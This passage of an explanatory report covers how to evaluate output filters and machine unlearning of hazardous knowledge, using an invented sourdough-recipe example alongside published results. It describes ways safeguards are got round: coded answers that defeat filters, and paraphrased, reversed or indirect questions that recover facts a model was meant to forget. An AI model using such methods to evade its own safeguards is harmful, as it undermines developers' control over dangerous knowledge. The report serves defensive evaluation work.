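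The theorem applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real ones. It also does not rule out a filter that blocks every program it cannot show to be harmless. Such a filter would err only by blocking some harmless programs.

Their second argument applies to texts of limited length:

1. Putting a text into a reversible code does not change what it tells a reader who knows the code. If the text is forbidden, the coded version must be forbidden too.
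2. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some code turns the first into the second.
3. A filter that sees only the answer does not know which codes the reader knows.
4. Any permitted answer could therefore be a forbidden text in code, so a consistent filter must either permit everything or forbid everything.

The proof assumes that the model can apply any code a user describes, and it forbids an answer if there is any possibility that the answer encodes forbidden content. A practical filter can work with probabilities and allow a weather forecast because it is very unlikely to be an encoded bread recipe. Filters that read the whole conversation also have more evidence than the filter in the proof. Glukhov and colleagues do not extend this second proof to checks on what users write.

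The second step is also less worrying than it seems. A code that turns one particular forecast into the sourdough recipe may have to contain the recipe, in which case the user already has the secret and the model's answer adds nothing. But a short, general code contains no recipe, so the argument still rules out a guarantee for filters that see only answers.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring. The account reviews and trusted access programs of 2026 take much the same approach. Limiting the model to a list of pre-approved answers could provide a stronger guarantee, but would make the model far less useful.

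Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to reach a similar conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their argument uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. If such puzzles exist, then for some models and harmful prompts, any filter much faster than the model will fail to tell the harmful prompts from innocent ones. Real filters usually need much less compute than the models they guard, so the assumed speed gap is realistic.

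Their theorem about outputs applies even to filters that use more computation than the model. For any model, they construct a second model and a standard of harm. The second model's answers are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers.

Both theorems prove that such cases exist, not that they are common. Ball and colleagues admit that the models they construct are contrived, but argue that flaws that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves used one to steal more than $60 million through the cryptocurrency system Ethereum. Such attacks are a good reason not to dismiss the theorems, but they don't show that ordinary language models have the constructed flaw.

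The standard of harm matters more for choosing a unit. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize. A plain statement of "16 hours at 12 °C" meets that condition, so their theorem is little obstacle to blocking it. The theorem is a greater obstacle when harm depends on distant consequences, as in their example of a business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain clients. Defining the unit more broadly and more by purpose therefore brings a filter closer to the cases where the theorem could apply.

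The theorems also concern filters without access to the model's internals. The proofs therefore do not cover the classifiers Anthropic and OpenAI now use, which read activations, but that does not show these classifiers are reliable. The evidence for them comes from testing. In roughly 1,700 hours of attempts on Anthropic's 2026 system, paid testers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight test questions. Experts outside that program did find such methods for an intermediate version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

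## Testing one model at all four levels

A model that can no longer recite the sourdough recipe may still answer questions about it, so the same model can pass a test at one level and fail at another. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, showed this by scoring eight unlearning methods on six criteria:

1. **Verbatim text.** The model should not continue a passage from the forget set in the original words.
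2. **Knowledge.** It should not be able to answer questions about the forget set.
3. **Privacy.** Nobody should be able to tell that the model trained on the forget set.
4. **Usefulness.** It should still answer questions about the retain set.
5. **Scale.** Unlearning should also work on large forget sets.
6. **Repetition.** It should keep working when removal requests arrive one after another.

The researchers trained models with 7 billion weights on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, then tried to remove some of the articles or all of the books (the forget sets). They also trained reference models without the forget sets. Six of the eight removal methods were versions of gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), some with protection for the model's other knowledge. The other two start by overtraining a copy of the model on the forget set. The task vectors method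 then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights, while Who's Harry Potter lowers the probability of words that the overtrained copy makes more likely.

The table gives some of the 2024 results. Verbatim text, knowledge and usefulness are ROUGE-L scores out of 100.

| Model | Verbatim text | Knowledge | Privacy (0 is best) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
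| News: retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| News: gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| News: NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| Books: original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Books: retrained reference | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |
| Books: Who's Harry Potter | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 63.6 |

On the news articles, NPO with training on the retain set reproduced less text than the reference model but kept much more of the knowledge. Who's Harry Potter stopped most recitation of the books but left the knowledge almost untouched. Both models would have passed a test that checked only for copied text.

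The privacy score measures how well a tester can distinguish articles in the forget set from similar articles that were never in the model's training data, compared with the same attempt on the reference model. A large negative score means the tester can still recognize the forgotten articles as training data. A large positive score means the articles stand out as unusually unfamiliar, which also reveals that they were removed. Plain gradient ascent came closest to zero on the news articles, but only by leaving the model unable to answer anything. The methods did more damage to the model's usefulness with larger forget sets and repeated requests.

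MUSE covers only part of the range from exact text to ability, because it does not test separately for equivalent procedures or general ability. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports MUSE scores for seven earlier methods on the news articles. All seven did best on verbatim text and worst on repeated requests.

### Other questions, other verdicts

Later studies found that even questions about the same facts differed greatly in how much they revealed. Peleg and colleagues asked about the Challenger disaster using direct, reversed and indirect questions. Applied to the bread recipe, a direct question would be "At what temperature does the dough rest?" and a reversed one "Which bread rests at 12 °C?" An indirect question would identify the bread by clues other than its name. After RMU training on the older dataset, direct questions revealed 4 percent of the facts. Adding indirect questions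 raised this to 80 percent, and reversed questions alone revealed every fact.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, compared direct questions with six kinds that require several steps of reasoning. Their forgetting score is

forgetting score = 1 − accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before

After unlearning with a method called PALU, Qwen3-14B scored 80 percent for forgetting on direct questions but −1 percent on questions that reason backward from a false consequence, where its accuracy had not fallen. A Llama model unlearned with PALU scored 21 percent on direct questions and 79 percent on questions that work by elimination, so direct questions don't consistently overstate or understate forgetting. A high score on a multi-step question can also mean that unlearning damaged the model's reasoning but left the fact in place.

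Small changes in wording also affect the results. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that adding paraphrased questions to RWKU, a test about famous people, revealed knowledge that the original questions had missed. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) ranked nine kinds of English paraphrase and found that changing a modal verb, such as "must" or "can", left the answers most accessible.

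A model can also fail at the level of exact text without gaining any general ability. *Hubble* (2025) put questions from standard tests into the training data. The models memorized those questions but mostly did no better on new questions from the same tests, and sometimes did worse. The study also found that results for exact text depend on the measure. When a Wikipedia passage appeared four times in training, the larger model gave it a detectably higher probability, but a test of exact continuation showed no difference until the passage appeared 16 times.

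Some measures are unreliable. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, trained 30 models with a set of facts and 30 without them, then checked whether common measures could distinguish the two groups. When one model was drawn at random from each group, ROUGE scored the model with the facts higher only 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Tests of answers can also miss information that remains inside a model. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, run the original model on a question but replace the activations in one layer with those of the unlearned model. If the original can still produce the answer, the replacement activations must contain the information. For each layer, they calculate

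share erased = drop in the answer's log-probability with the unlearned model's activations ÷ drop with the retrained model's activations

The weighted average across layers runs from 0 for intact knowledge to 1 for knowledge erased as fully as in the retrained model. This measure ranked 97 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 72 percent for ROUGE in the same study. But the test used small models and made-up authors, and the method needs a retrained model to compare against.

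### A three-step test for hazardous knowledge

The abstraction-filtration-comparison test from *Altai* is one way to organize such measurements. The version below is a proposal assembled from the sources, none of which tests it as a whole.

The developer describes the target at each level by writing down the exact text, the equivalent procedures, the separate facts and the ability that would count as instances of it. For procedures and abilities, the developer also has to specify a reader, such as a home baker with a year's experience.

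**The developer filters out what should stay.** Common knowledge and anything that legitimate work needs come off the removal list, with a reason written beside each item. These items then test for excessive removal, since the model should retain them. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) says that in copyright, the details of filtration depend heavily on the particular work. Haviv and colleagues point out that courts filter as of the date of the alleged infringement, so an element can lose protection once it becomes standard. A hazard filter likewise needs a date, because a secret may become common knowledge.

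Filtering can change the verdict on a real test. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people reviewed 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One asked which command changes a file's permissions. If a model guesses on the 108 dangerous questions and keeps its original accuracy of 58 percent on the other 20, its expected score is

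(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) ÷ 128 ≈ 30%

If it answers all 20 harmless questions correctly, the expected score is 37 percent, the same score the paper's own unlearning method achieved. That score is 12 points short of complete removal without the filter, but could indicate complete removal with it.

**Compare the model with a named baseline on what remains.** The simplest comparison is

gap = score of the tested model − score of the baseline

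The baseline for removal is a retrained reference model or a named substitute, and the baseline for uplift is what users achieve with their usual resources.

Chance is often a poor baseline. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* also reports that Gemma 2 9B could guess many of TOFU's multiple-choice answers without having trained on the made-up authors. For example, one question mentions a novelist's Chilean background, and only one of the six options describes books that draw on it. For WMDP, *SHRED* (2026) found that only 46 percent of the cybersecurity questions had any long keyword from the correct answer in the texts that developers use for unlearning, and many of those matches were coincidences. A model retrained without those texts could therefore still score well above the 25 percent expected by chance.

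Comparison with a reference model can also reveal a false pass. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), unlearned models answered some science questions wrongly, but answered 25 percent of those questions correctly in all other orders of the options. The retrained model did so for only 6 percent, which means that much of the knowledge had survived in the unlearned models.

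### The bread recipe before and after unlearning

Suppose a developer tries to remove the sourdough recipe from a model. The scores in this example are invented. The baseline is a model retrained without any page that states the resting step, and the developer's model passes if its score is within 5 points of the baseline's.

The recipe contains ten facts: four ingredient weights, the number of folds, the time and temperature of the long rest, the length of the final rest, the oven temperature and the baking time. The developer excludes eight because any baker would guess them, leaving the time and temperature of the long rest, 16 hours and 12 °C.

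| Unit | What the score counts, in percent | Before | After | Baseline | Gap after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Attempts to continue the recipe that reproduce the resting sentence | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Equivalent procedures | Requests for the recipe, in many wordings and languages, that get a usable version | 85 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Pass |
| Facts | Correct answers to direct questions about the two remaining facts | 90 | 26.5 | 4.5 | 22 | Fail |
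| General ability | Bakers who ask only for more aroma and arrive at this loaf within seven batches | 64 | 62 | 60 | 2 | Pass |

The model now refuses almost every request for the whole recipe but often answers narrow questions about individual steps. A developer who banned only the text or equivalent procedures would release the model, while one who banned the facts would not.

Whether the model passes on general ability depends on the baseline. The original model scored only 4 points above the one retrained without the forbidden pages, so it would have passed before any unlearning. That comparison measures how much the forbidden pages added, which is little for a model that can already plan good experiments. If the baseline is instead bakers with only cookbooks, and they succeed 25 percent of the time, the gap is 37 points and the model fails.

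The result for facts depends on the filter. Suppose the unlearned model and the baseline both correctly answer 90 percent of questions about each of the eight ordinary facts. On questions about the resting time, the unlearned model scores 45 percent and the baseline scores 5 percent. On questions about the temperature, the unlearned model scores 8 percent and the baseline scores 4 percent.

| Facts left after filtering | Unlearned model | Baseline | Gap | Verdict |
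|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 77.3 | 72.9 | 4.4 | Pass |
| Time and temperature | 26.5 | 4.5 | 22 | Fail |
| Temperature only | 8 | 4 | 4 | Pass |

Without a filter, the model passes because the eight ordinary facts dilute the leak. It also passes if the filter removes the resting time. Removing it might seem reasonable, since anyone can calculate the time from the temperature.

That reasoning is wrong because the calculation also works in reverse, so the 12 °C can be calculated from the 16 hours. Before filtering out a fact, the developer has to check whether it reveals one of the remaining facts when combined with public knowledge. Deep unlearning requires a similar check.

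### The four units compared

| Unit | What counts as an instance | Measure | Baseline | Typical false pass | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | The resting sentence or a near-copy | Probability of continuing the text; overlap in wording | A model retrained without the recipe pages | The recipe in Fahrenheit or Polish | The same sentence with 32 °C |
| Equivalent procedures | Instructions that let a named reader make the loaf | Expert or model judge with a list of critical details | The retrained model's answers to the same requests | A professional's shorthand that the judge doesn't understand | An ordinary sourdough recipe with similar steps |
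| Facts | The resting time or temperature, stated or implied | Direct, reversed and indirect questions; retraining on other facts | A model retrained without any page that states them | Failure on direct questions only | A correct guess from the options |
| General ability | Help that gets a user to the loaf, whatever its source | Uplift trial; new problems | Users with their usual resources | A trial with too few people or too little time | Good advice on unrelated doughs |

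Except in the last row, the baselines in the table suit a developer who wants to know what the recipe pages added to the model. A developer who wants to stop the model from giving the secret at all must instead set the acceptable score as a fixed limit, such as one leak in 10,000 requests.

### Does the filter hide a policy judgment?

One objection to filtration is that it presents a political or commercial choice as if it were a measurement. A developer who wants a model to pass can declare the leaked fact common knowledge. Experts may also disagree in good faith about what legitimate work needs, and a single score hides their disagreement. Similarly, Yoon and colleagues argue that when a target is defined with a network of facts, someone still has to choose how far it extends, because the training data don't determine this.

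The filter does require judgment, but leaving it out doesn't avoid that judgment. Whoever put the question about file permissions into WMDP had already treated that knowledge as part of the target, without giving a reason that others could dispute. Developers make the same kind of judgment when they choose examples for a retain set. Automating the filter would not remove the judgment either. Liu and colleagues had a model filter the elements of pictures, but someone still had to write its instructions.

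A developer can make the judgment harder to abuse by choosing the filter before seeing any scores, having people outside the unlearning team review the reasons for that choice, and reporting the verdict under several reasonable filters. If the bread model passes with one filter and fails with another, readers should see both results. This will show a biologist and a security official which items they disagree about filtering out, though it won't make them agree.

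### Could the target description help someone misuse it?

A good filter discards everything a competent baker already knows and keeps the few details that matter. For a dangerous subject, the filtered list could therefore be more useful to an attacker than the original document. It would also be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

The developer should therefore not publish the full list. WMDP's questions are public, but access to the texts for unlearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity is controlled, as *SHRED* describes. For the bread recipe, the developer could publish the general categories, the baseline, the number of items filtered out for each reason and the final scores. Selected outside testers would see the two numbers.

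This makes it harder for others to check whether the developer changed the filter after seeing the results. To allow that check, the developer could add a long, secret random number to the list and publish a hash of the two together. If the hash covered only the list, anyone could work out its contents by hashing all 2,048 plausible combinations of time and temperature and finding the match. An auditor who later received the list and the number could confirm that neither had changed.

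Even a published category such as "the time and temperature of one step" reveals some information. If such a general hint would help the people the developer most needs to stop, the developer should publish only the subject and the overall verdict, and accept that the public will have to rely on the auditors.
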